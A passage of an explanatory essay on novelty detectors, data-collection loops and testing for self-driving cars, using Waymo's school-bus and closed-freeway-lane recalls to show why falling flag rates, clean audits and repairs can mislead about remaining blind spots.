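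To keep false alarms at 10% in the world with drift, it can flag at most 100 of the 145. If it flags the top 100 in the world with unfamiliar inputs, it catches 100/145 of them, or 69%. In general, for a false-positive rate α and a contamination rate π (the share of unfamiliar inputs), it can catch at most

α / (π + α · (1 − π)).

With α = 0.10 and π = 0.05 this gives 0.10/0.145 = 0.69. The ceiling is 0.92 at 1% contamination and 0.53 at 10%.

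A few labels raise the ceiling, which no amount of unlabelled data can do. In the contaminated world, 50 of the 145 highest-scoring inputs are unfamiliar, while in the drifted world none are. If a person labels ten of the 145 at random in the contaminated world, the chance of missing every unfamiliar input is about 1.2%.

The ceiling describes a worst case, in which unfamiliar inputs score the same as the most unusual familiar ones. Most unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect. Balachandran's method for resetting the threshold kept false alarms at 4.2% on average and caught a median of 67% as many unfamiliar inputs as a perfectly placed threshold would. That is close to 69%, but the test inputs were not the worst case, so some of the loss comes from the method's conservative threshold rather than the limit in the theorem.

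### What correct labels leave in place

The theory of self-poisoning covers detectors that label their own data. If people label every new entry correctly, wrong entries don't accumulate, so this failure doesn't occur. The experiments used fixed features, so they don't show what happens when engineers retrain the model between rounds.

Correct labels don't remove the effects of selection. Every record in Ensign and colleagues' urn model was true, and the patrols still converged on one region. A model may also fail to learn from correct labels. A correctly labelled towed pickup adds nothing to impurity as Balachandran defines it, even if the model keeps mispredicting where such pickups will go.

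Remote humans also make mistakes, and their wrong answers can enter the training data as labels. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 novelty detectors on 396 image classifiers, many of them trained on faulty labels. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was 0.94 with clean labels, 0.90 with 9% of labels wrong and 0.86 with 40% wrong. They also found that most detectors were poor at separating familiar images that the classifier got wrong from unfamiliar ones. Human errors of this kind don't compound as a model's do, unless labellers start from the model's suggestion and tend to accept it.

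## What do Waymo's repeated failures show about fixing a weakness once it is known?

A collection loop has to repair weaknesses as well as find them, and a repair that works on recorded data may still fail on the road. Two problems with Waymo's cars offer evidence of how repairs perform there. The cars have driven past stopped school buses since September 2025 and into freeway construction zones since April 2026. Waymo updated every affected car after learning of each problem, but more incidents followed. Many of the details are Waymo's own account, taken from recall reports it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

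### An update that created a weakness

When a US school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, a folding sign on its side, drivers generally have to stop and stay stopped. In September 2025, some Waymo cars began driving on too early after slowing or stopping for buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September.

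The cars already had features to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the road. Presumably the new method more often predicted that a stopped bus was about to pull out, though the recall report doesn't include that detail.

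The older features had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. The weakness came from combining the two, so a test of the predictions alone could easily have missed it. School buses had become similar to the "forgotten" inputs that Aljundi and colleagues measured. Waymo doesn't specify whether the change involved retraining or hand-written code, so the case is not evidence against training on flagged inputs in particular. It does show that an update can create a weakness even in a situation as familiar as meeting a stopped school bus.

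Waymo's field monitoring identified what the company later determined was the first known case of the problem. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The monitoring may or may not have involved Waymo's Critic. The police issued no citation.

That month, an Atlanta television station aired a video of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus, as Wessling (2025) recounts in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and Waymo's engineers found the cause the same month while analysing a rise in such events. The company might have found it just as quickly without the video and the citations, so the discovery is only weak evidence for the value of outside reports.

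On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a fix without waiting for its next regular release, and the fix reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The updated software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This changes what the car does with its prediction, and the recall report doesn't mention any change to the prediction method. Waymo also worked with the Austin school district to collect targeted data on bus lights.

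Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. When a company has already updated its software, a recall is mainly a formal record of the defect and its remedy. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to its cars illegally passing school buses, and of no collisions. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

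The Austin school district (Austin ISD, 2025) disagreed that the problem was solved. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, it counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school. Because the update took until 17 November to reach every car, some or all of the five violations may have involved the old software.

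Outside reports were most clearly useful here for checking a repair that the company already believed in. But they cover only places where somebody is recording. Austin has school buses with cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, while a city without such cameras would report few violations whatever the true rate. The records depend partly on where people looked, as with the police patrols that Ensign and colleagues studied.

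### A wrong answer from a remote worker

On 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the fix was complete, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

It was a clear day and the road was dry. The school bus had stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The empty Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistance worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle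 behind it followed, and there was no crash.

The car stopped correctly and sent the right question, so the request for help was triggered as it should have been, but the label the worker gave was wrong. The November fix presumably couldn't help, because it keeps the car stopped for a bus with active signals, and the worker had just indicated that there were none. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the worker may have had a poor view or misunderstood the question.

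Without outside video, this incident could have looked like a success, because the car's software was uncertain, a person gave an answer, and the trip continued without a crash. If a company trained on such answers, this one would become a wrong label on an input that was already difficult for the car. A novelty detector refitted on the same recording might then classify the scene as familiar.

Asking a second worker would help, though less than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose the fleet asks 1,000 times a week about buses whose signals are active, and workers wrongly answer "No" once in 200 times. With one worker per question, cars would pass about five of these buses a week. If a car needed a "No" from two workers, and their mistakes were independent, cars would pass about one every 40 weeks. But two people watching the same unclear video will often make the same mistake, just as models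 trained on the same labels do. Cars could also wait longer before acting on a "No", which would delay them but is much less dangerous than passing a bus while children are crossing.

### What the recall query can settle

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (RQ26006) covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified came after November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

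Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, which is a bad sign for the repair but doesn't show that it failed. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, so most incidents could fall in the longer period afterwards even if the rate had dropped. The agency has kept the total count confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which draws on the filing.

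In each incident a car passed a stopped bus, which can have several causes. The old defect may have survived in situations the engineers didn't test, or a later release may have created another one. The car may also have asked a remote worker for help and received a wrong answer, as in January. More examples of buses might correct a mistake in recognition, but they would do little about a remote worker's mistake. Until the causes are public, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the original weakness remains.

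Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that no Waymo car has passed a stopped school bus since then. A citation requires someone to record the violation and someone to act on it, and the first known Waymo event led to no citation. The period since March also includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

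### Back into the cones

Waymo's second problem began in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, when one of its cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put measures in place to improve how its cars detect and respond to closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

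NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two possible causes of the May events, and both may have contributed. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. More examples of cones and closure signs could improve recognition, but a car that recognises the cones and still drives between them to avoid something else needs a better way of ranking its options. Xiaomi's engineers diagnose failures in a similar way before they collect data.

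Waymo's June update covered both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Slowing down is a sensible precaution because it doesn't require the car to be certain. Waymo also improved how it identifies planned construction in advance and let remote workers do more to help a car that had entered a zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software.

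Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. The next recall report, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), describes an update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The following day, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

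California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy later that month and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

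The November incidents look much like those in May, which suggests that the June update didn't fully fix the weakness. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the November recall also includes Waymo's newer sixth-generation system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. The cause may also differ between incidents. Still, an incomplete fix would not be surprising, since Xiaomi's models also kept failing at some roadworks after targeted training.

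Keeping the cars off freeways removes the danger there but doesn't change the model. The cars no longer encounter freeway construction in deployment, so errors and flags there both fall to zero. Waymo also stops collecting new examples, unless it sends cars there with human drivers. A team that looked only at the flag rate could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to handle freeway construction.

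The published causes of these failures mostly point to problems other than novelty detection. In the original school bus defect, the car had already begun to yield to the bus, so it is unclear whether flagging the bus as unfamiliar would have kept the car still. In January, the car did request help. A detector might have helped on the Phoenix ramps if it had flagged the closure signs as unusual, but a car that recognises a coned-off lane and enters it anyway has a different problem. For the later school bus and freeway incidents, too little is public to establish whether any detector should have flagged the scene, or whether one did.

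### Fewer injuries, repeated mistakes

Waymo's overall crash record is very good. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The analysis ends before the autumn's freeway incidents, but Waymo reports no injuries from those, so including them would not have changed the figure.

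This record is consistent with the recalls, because an injury rate mostly reflects common kinds of driving and leaves out dangerous acts that happen to hurt nobody. Suppose a fleet illegally passed 100 school buses a year and one pass in 1,000 injured a child. That would add one injury every ten years on average. If an update made the violations ten times as common, they would add one injury a year, which would be hard to notice among the fleet's other crashes. The injury rate is therefore the right figure for comparing Waymo with human drivers overall, but a poor one for checking whether a particular repair worked.

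Human drivers don't set a high standard around school buses, either. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that January morning. If Waymo's figure is roughly right, replacing all its rides with human driving would probably injure more people than its bus violations do.

But a fleet of cars running the same software can repeat one mistake many times before anyone intervenes. Five of the April events happened on one day, and the seven cars in May all entered closed lanes on a single day. Human drivers also follow each other into mistakes, as some may have done in Austin, but most don't share a defect from a software update. Shared software makes an early report more valuable, because restricting the whole fleet after the first car enters a closure could keep the next six out.

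## Do fewer flags mean fewer blind spots?

The flag rate can fall because the model has learned or because the detector has become less sensitive. Other measurements can distinguish these causes, and we can calculate what each would show for a hypothetical fleet that encounters three kinds of scene.

Common scenes are ordinary traffic, which the model nearly always handles. Odd-looking scenes, such as a pickup being towed backwards, give it a lot of trouble, and the detector flags all of them. Misread scenes look familiar, but the model often gets their meaning wrong, and the detector never flags them. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives an example that could belong in this last group. A person stands with a hand on a stop sign's pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole,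 the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set contains pedestrians, poles and stop signs, so a detector might not flag the scene.

| Kind of scene | Share of scenes | Model's error rate | Flagged? | Contribution to total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 98% | 0.1% | Never | 0.098% |
| Odd-looking | 1.5% | 20% | Always | 0.300% |
| Misread | 0.5% | 30% | Never | 0.150% |

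The model gets 0.548% of all scenes wrong, including 0.248% that the detector doesn't flag. After the fleet labels odd-looking scenes, retrains the model and refits the detector, the flag rate falls from 1.5% to 0.1%. All the scenes still flagged are odd-looking.

| | Before | After, if the model learned | After, if it learned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Error on odd-looking scenes | 20% | 2% | 20% |
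| Total error | 0.548% | 0.278% | 0.548% |
| Unflagged error | 0.248% | 0.276% | 0.528% |

The flag rate drops fifteenfold whether or not the model learned anything. With a threshold that always flags a fixed share of inputs, the rate wouldn't have changed. Unflagged error rises in both cases, because even the improved model gets a few odd-looking scenes wrong and the detector no longer flags most of them. A team that tracked only unflagged error would think a successful round had made things slightly worse, so it needs to track total error too.

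The misread scenes are just as dangerous as before. If the model learned, they now cause 54% of its errors, up from 27%. As the loop reduces errors on the scenes it can flag, blind spots make up a larger share of the errors that remain.

If the model learned nothing, the cars have also lost some protection, because the new detector flags only one in fifteen odd-looking scenes, while the old one flagged them all. A flag can make a car slow down or call a remote worker. In his summary of an earlier paper, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that self-driving cars will need to detect surprises to stay safe.

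Labellers see the flagged scenes anyway, so checking the model's answers against their labels takes little extra work. In the example, the new detector flags 1,000 of a million scenes, and the model gets about 20 of those wrong if it learned and 200 if it didn't. The difference is this clear only because the example gives every odd-looking scene the same error rate. In a real fleet, the scenes still flagged are probably the strangest, and the model could keep failing on those after learning the rest.

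### Auditing at random

A random audit avoids that problem because it doesn't use the detector to choose scenes. In 10,000 random scenes, the team should find about 28 errors if the model learned and 55 if it did not. Those counts typically vary by five to seven errors by chance. If the team decides that the model learned whenever it finds 40 or fewer errors, it will be wrong about 1% of the time when the model did learn and 2% when it didn't. An audit of 1,000 scenes would find about three errors or about five, which are too close to distinguish the two cases reliably.

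No trigger would keep these scenes, so the fleet has to save them deliberately. They should also come from many different drives, because neighbouring frames show the same street.

The labels need to be more accurate than the model. If labellers make mistakes on 0.5% of scenes and the model is right on those, the audit counts 50 false errors, nearly twice the number of real errors the improved model makes. A second person can quickly recheck the hundred or so scenes where the label and the model differ. This recheck will miss scenes where the labeller and the model make the same mistake.

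Most of the effort goes into scenes that the model gets right. The 10,000 scenes include about 150 odd-looking ones and 50 misread ones, and the misread ones yield about 15 errors. That's enough to show that the model has a problem with familiar-looking scenes, but perhaps not enough to identify the problem if the errors have several causes.

### Running the old detector beside the new one

To find the scenes whose status changed, the team can keep a frozen copy of the original detector, including the network that computes its features, and run it alongside the new one. Scenes that only the frozen detector flags are scenes the new detector has started to accept. In the example, they make up 1.4% of the total, so about 15,000 random recordings contain 210 of them. In a sample of 200 of these, people should find 4 errors if the model learned and 40 if it did not. This separates the two cases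 better than the audit of 10,000 scenes, with a fiftieth of the labels.

But the frozen detector only selects the kinds of scenes it used to flag. Suppose the retrained model learned the odd-looking scenes but became worse at ordinary traffic, and its error on common scenes rose from 0.1% to 0.4%. Total error would be 0.572%, higher than before the round. The frozen comparison would still show 4 errors in 200, which would look like a success, while the random audit would show about 57 errors. The frozen comparison also misses the misread scenes, because neither detector flags them.

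The frozen detector's flag rate can't replace labels either. With the same traffic, it stays at 1.5% whether or not the model learned, because the detector itself hasn't changed. A change in the rate means the traffic has changed, but without labels, a drift in ordinary scenes can look the same as an influx of unfamiliar ones.

There is good evidence that a fixed detector can predict errors before anyone trains on what it flags. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tested two policies for robot arms. They used an image generator to edit photographs of the robot's workspace, for instance by adding a person near the table, and measured how far each edited picture lay from normal ones in the policy's internal features. They set the threshold so that the share of normal pictures above it matched the policy's normal failure rate. The prediction for each new condition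 was then simply

success rate ≈ 1 − share of edited pictures flagged.

In more than 500 trials on physical robots across twelve conditions, the predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. Raising or lowering the table cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing nearby made hardly any difference. The method ranked these two conditions correctly.

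The researchers then collected training data in the three conditions with the worst predictions, and success there rose two- to sevenfold. A frozen copy of the detector would still give the same pictures the same scores, so its flag rate, which had been a useful guide to errors before this training, would keep predicting the old success rates.

Paplhám and colleagues give a more general reason not to expect a detector to measure error. The best possible score for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is

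(density among unfamiliar inputs) / (density among familiar inputs).

This ratio does not include the model's loss, so an excellent model and a terrible one would have the same ideal novelty detector if they faced the same familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### A test set that the triggers did not choose

A team can also keep a permanent set of rare scenes for testing. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend building test sets to cover a range of scenarios and operating conditions. If engineers fill the permanent set with flagged scenes, it will contain none that the model misread without flagging, so the model can pass and still have the same blind spots. Crash reports, complaints from other road users and staged scenes are better sources.

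On a test set with 200 odd-looking and 200 misread scenes, the model makes about 4 errors on the odd-looking scenes if it learned and 40 if it did not, but about 60 on the misread scenes either way. This is the only measurement so far that would clearly show that the loop had not reduced errors on the misread scenes. It works only if someone already knew enough about those scenes to include them in the test set.

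Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, makes the same objection to test tracks and simulators, saying that each "only tests things you have thought of". People are also unreliable judges of which changes matter. They could reasonably have expected the robot in Majumdar and colleagues' experiments to cope with a slightly different table height, because it had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in varied positions. A test set should therefore include some changes that look harmless.

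When a model fails a rare-case test, engineers naturally want to collect similar examples and train on them. After that, passing the test is weaker evidence about how the model handles other cases. The test score also doesn't estimate the error rate on the road. In the example, the error rate on the test would be 16% if the model learned and 25% if it didn't, while the true error rates would be well below 1%.

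### Choosing test labels without fooling yourself

Random audits use thousands of labels on scenes the model handles well. In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) instead choose scenes likely to contain errors, then correct the estimate with importance weights. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth derived these weights for active learning and recommended them for evaluating finished models.

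A good choice of scenes can make the estimate much more precise. Let the true losses on N scenes be ℓ₁ to ℓ_N, and pick one scene with probability proportional to its loss, so that q = ℓ / Σℓ. The importance weight for a single pick is 1/(N · q), and the weighted loss is

ℓ / (N · q) = Σℓ / N.

This is the exact average loss whichever scene is drawn, so one label would be enough. But the method requires already knowing all the losses, which would make the estimate unnecessary.

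Kossen and colleagues therefore use a second model, the surrogate, to guess where the first is wrong. To estimate the error rate, they pick each input with a probability proportional to

1 − (surrogate's probability for the model's answer).

If the model classifies a picture as a coat and the surrogate gives "coat" a probability of 30%, the score is 0.7. If the surrogate gives it 99%, the score is 0.01.

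The surrogate's predictions must be able to differ from the model's. When Kossen and colleagues used the model as its own surrogate on clothing images, with only 250 training examples, the estimates were worse than with random sampling. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and takes little compute, gave the best estimates because its mistakes differed from the model's. With 50,000 training images, an ensemble avoided most of the model's confident errors. The model's own uncertainty had understated these errors by orders of magnitude. Active testing then needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100. Without the weights, the error estimated from the chosen labels was clearly too high.

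The best scores for choosing test data are not the best for choosing training data. In testing, a score that isolates epistemic uncertainty did worse than plain entropy, even when the model served as its own surrogate. The model learns nothing from an error on a hopelessly blurred image, but that error still counts toward the total test error.

A surrogate that shares the model's blind spots can make the estimate badly misleading without making it biased. The estimate is still correct on average over many samples, but a team draws only one. In the example, suppose the surrogate is as confident about misread scenes as the model is, so each is a tenth as likely to be drawn as in a random sample. If the model learned, its true error is 0.278%. A sample of 1,000 labels contains on average 0.5 misread scenes and 0.15 errors on them. About 86% of such samples contain no errors on misread scenes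 and give an estimate of total error near 0.13%, less than half the true figure. Most of the others contain one such error, which has a weight of ten and adds a percentage point to the estimate.

Weights can't correct for scenes that have no chance of selection, so Kossen and colleagues set a minimum selection probability for every input. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) mixes in a small share ε of random selection for the same purpose. With ε at 10%, every scene is at least a tenth as likely to be picked as in a random sample. This keeps the weights below about ten, but the estimates can still be jumpy, as just described.

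Their main addition uses a powerful outside model that can label every scene cheaply but not perfectly. Treating its labels as true would bias the estimate. Instead, they use them to check whether the sample was unusually hard. Suppose the outside model disagrees with the fleet's model on 0.4% of all scenes, but on 0.6% of the sample after weighting. The sample probably contains too many difficult scenes, so they subtract

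λ × (0.6% − 0.4%)

from the estimated error, where λ sets the strength of the correction. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the estimated error and the correction. A correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of the variance. On misread scenes, an outside model that makes the same mistakes never disagrees, and so contributes nothing.

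A fleet could usefully add active testing to its random audits, particularly to measure performance on odd-looking scenes. Replacing the audits with it would be risky, because its ability to reduce the number of labels needed depends on a surrogate model that can predict the errors, and models are bad at predicting the errors in their blind spots.

### What a clean record proves

Some failures are so rare that an audit won't contain any. If a failure has probability p on each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

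(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in n trials, 3/n is therefore an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If an audit of 10,000 scenes contains no example of some error, that error could still occur on 0.03% of scenes. A fleet that meets a million scenes a day would make it 300 times a day.

The 3/n rule also explains why road testing takes so long. Koopman considers a critical mishap that happens once in 100 million miles and advises testing for three to ten times that distance. Three times is the minimum, and is enough only if no such mishap occurs during testing. Ten times is a billion miles, which he estimates as about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

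Waymo's cars had covered about 270 million driverless miles by June 2026. If some kind of failure had never occurred in that distance, the 3/n rule would put its rate at no more than one in 90 million miles. That bound would be reassuring for minor failures but not quite low enough to rule out Koopman's critical mishap. The calculation also assumes that the software stayed the same. Strictly, every round of the loop resets the mileage count to zero, because a retrained model can fail where the old one did not, as Waymo's August 2025 release did with school buses. A team can reasonably carry over some confidence from earlier versions, but the 3/n rule gives no way to calculate how much.

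### Counting the kinds seen only once

The 3/n rule deals with one kind of failure named in advance. A team also wants to know how much of the road consists of kinds that it has never seen. Good and Turing worked on this problem while trying to break the Enigma cipher, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. Their estimate is

chance that the next input is of an unseen kind ≈ f₁ / n,

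where n is the number of inputs in a random sample and f₁ is the number of kinds that appear in it exactly once.

If a random sample of 10,000 scenes contains 40 kinds that appear only once, a scene picked at random from it has a 40 in 10,000 chance, or 0.4%, of being the only one of its kind. A new scene is in nearly the same position as the picked one is relative to the other 9,999, so its chance of being an unseen kind is also about 0.4%. Any one unseen kind that the team had named beforehand probably makes up less than 0.03% of scenes, but together the unseen kinds may make up more than ten times that. The estimate covers only their combined share and doesn't identify the unseen kinds or measure whether the model would handle them.

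It also depends on what counts as a kind. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the idea to kinds seen fewer than a chosen number of times. Their "blind spots" are gaps in the data, whether or not the model errs there. They report that about 95% of use falls into kinds seen fewer than five times, both for wristbands that recognise activities and for hospital admissions. But the hospital data has only 275 admissions, sorted by detailed diagnosis codes, so most codes were bound to be rare. In a public dataset of body movements, dividing 14 kinds by sensor tilt and movement intensity produced 78, and the measured gap grew although the data was the same. The 95% is therefore hard to interpret, but they are right that a system can have a low flag rate and still lack data for much of what it meets.

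The Good-Turing estimate requires a random sample, so it is invalid for data collected by triggers and can be too high or too low. If the detector stops flagging a kind after one example, every kind in the collection appears exactly once, and the formula gives a 100% chance that the next input is new. If engineers search for nine more examples of each kind they find, no kind appears only once and the estimate is zero, even though they have learned nothing about the kinds they haven't found. The share of unseen kinds on the road has not changed in either case.

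Software testers face this problem in fuzzing, where a tool feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. Greybox fuzzers use the results so far to choose the next inputs, much as a collection loop does. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for unguided testing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in greybox fuzzing. An engineer who trusted them might stop testing too early, when it would take orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

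Even a random sample can mislead if new kinds arrive together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which a single test run enters a rarely used part of a program and reaches about a thousand new pieces of code. After 100 runs, 1,021 pieces have appeared once, so the formula gives a probability of 10.2, which is impossible. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain a piece seen only once. There are three, which gives 3%. A car that drives past a carnival parade would also meet many new objects at once, so a fleet should probably count drives rather than objects.

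### Why fixing surprises may not slow them down

Koopman's heavy-tail argument is that even if a team found and fixed every surprise its cars met, safety might barely improve. In both of his examples, a car initially meets one unsafe surprise every million miles, and the company tests for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
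| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds met in a billion miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those | None left, with luck | 1.01 million |

If there are 100,000 kinds of problem, the company fixes about 1,000 and 99,000 remain, so surprises arrive 1% less often. Each repair would be real and pass its test, but riders would hardly notice a difference.

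Engineers can use Good and Turing's estimate to find out which situation a fleet is in. After a billion miles, both fleets have met about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds, almost none has appeared only once, so the next surprise will almost certainly be a repeat. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 have appeared only once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is a new kind is 99%. A tenth of the distance would be enough to tell the fleets apart. After 100 surprises, about 37 kinds would have appeared only once in the first fleet and nearly 100 in the second. The count has to use surprises found without triggers, and the software has to stay unchanged during the count, because a kind that engineers fix straight away can't repeat.

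The argument assumes that each repair fixes only one kind of surprise. If each of the 1,000 repairs also fixed 49 kinds that nobody had encountered, with no overlap, half the kinds would be gone and the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles. Some evidence supports such spillover. After Majumdar and colleagues retrained a robot on data from three difficult conditions, it also succeeded two to five times as often in conditions for which they had collected no data. But the test involved one robot on a tabletop and only conditions that the testers had thought of.

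Koopman's newer essay, which mentions school buses, adds that a repair may fail even in the kind of situation it was meant for. He suspects that systems trained end to end, as a single network from sensors to driving, are especially hard to correct. Unlike the events in the heavy-tail example, Waymo's failures at school buses and closed freeway lanes recurred, so a shortage of encounters can't be the whole explanation.

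He doubts that companies will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future, and expects robotaxis to depend on remote workers for a long time. The car must therefore detect when it needs help, and loosening the detector removes that ability. The problem grows with the fleet, since a fleet that drives ten times as far meets ten times as many surprises, even if it is no less safe per mile.

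### Making rare events happen more often

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think that the shape of the tail is beside the point. What matters is that dangerous events are rare and that driving involves a vast number of variables. They call this the curse of rarity, and they trace it to the way networks learn. Training estimates the best direction for adjusting the model by averaging over examples. If only one example in a million carries useful information, the other 999,999 contribute mostly noise. Under simplifying assumptions, Liu and Feng prove that

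variance using all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance using only the rare ones,

where r is 6 for an event with a probability of one in a million. The assumptions are strong: ordinary examples must contribute nothing on average, and be just as noisy as dangerous ones. Still, the result helps to explain why selecting rare examples is worth so much trouble. The curse also tightens as cars improve, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

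Importance weighting can also speed up testing, with a simulator in place of the trigger. The simulator can make dangerous behaviour far more common than it is on the road and then reduce its weight in the result. If drivers cut in dangerously once in 100,000 encounters on the road but once in ten in the simulator, each resulting crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash.

Importance weighting becomes unreliable in long, busy scenes because the weight for a sequence is the product of the weights for each action in it. If a simulator doubles the probability of each of 30 actions by other drivers, the weight for that sequence is 1/2³⁰, or about one billionth. A few simulated drives can then dominate the estimate. According to Liu and Feng's 2022 draft, most methods of this kind therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

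Liu, Feng and others avoided part of this problem by using reinforcement learning to train the surrounding cars on only the safety-critical moments. The simulated drivers learned when a dangerous manoeuvre would be most revealing. According to the University of Michigan (2023), this made testing thousands of times faster. A 1,000-fold speed-up would reduce Koopman's billion miles to a million.

This strongly answers the claim that testing must take hundreds of millions of miles, but only partly answers the heavy-tail argument. A simulator can produce combinations of ordinary manoeuvres that no engineer wrote down, and Koopman himself counts new combinations of familiar things among the edge cases. But it can't produce a kind of object or behaviour missing from its model of the world. NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing* describes the results as unbiased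 and notes that the researchers mainly modelled moving objects and the shape of the road. The estimate is therefore unbiased for that simulated traffic. If the simulator gives the driving software the position of every object directly, as many do, the tests can't include misread scenes, such as one where the car mistakes a worker's sign for one fixed in the ground.
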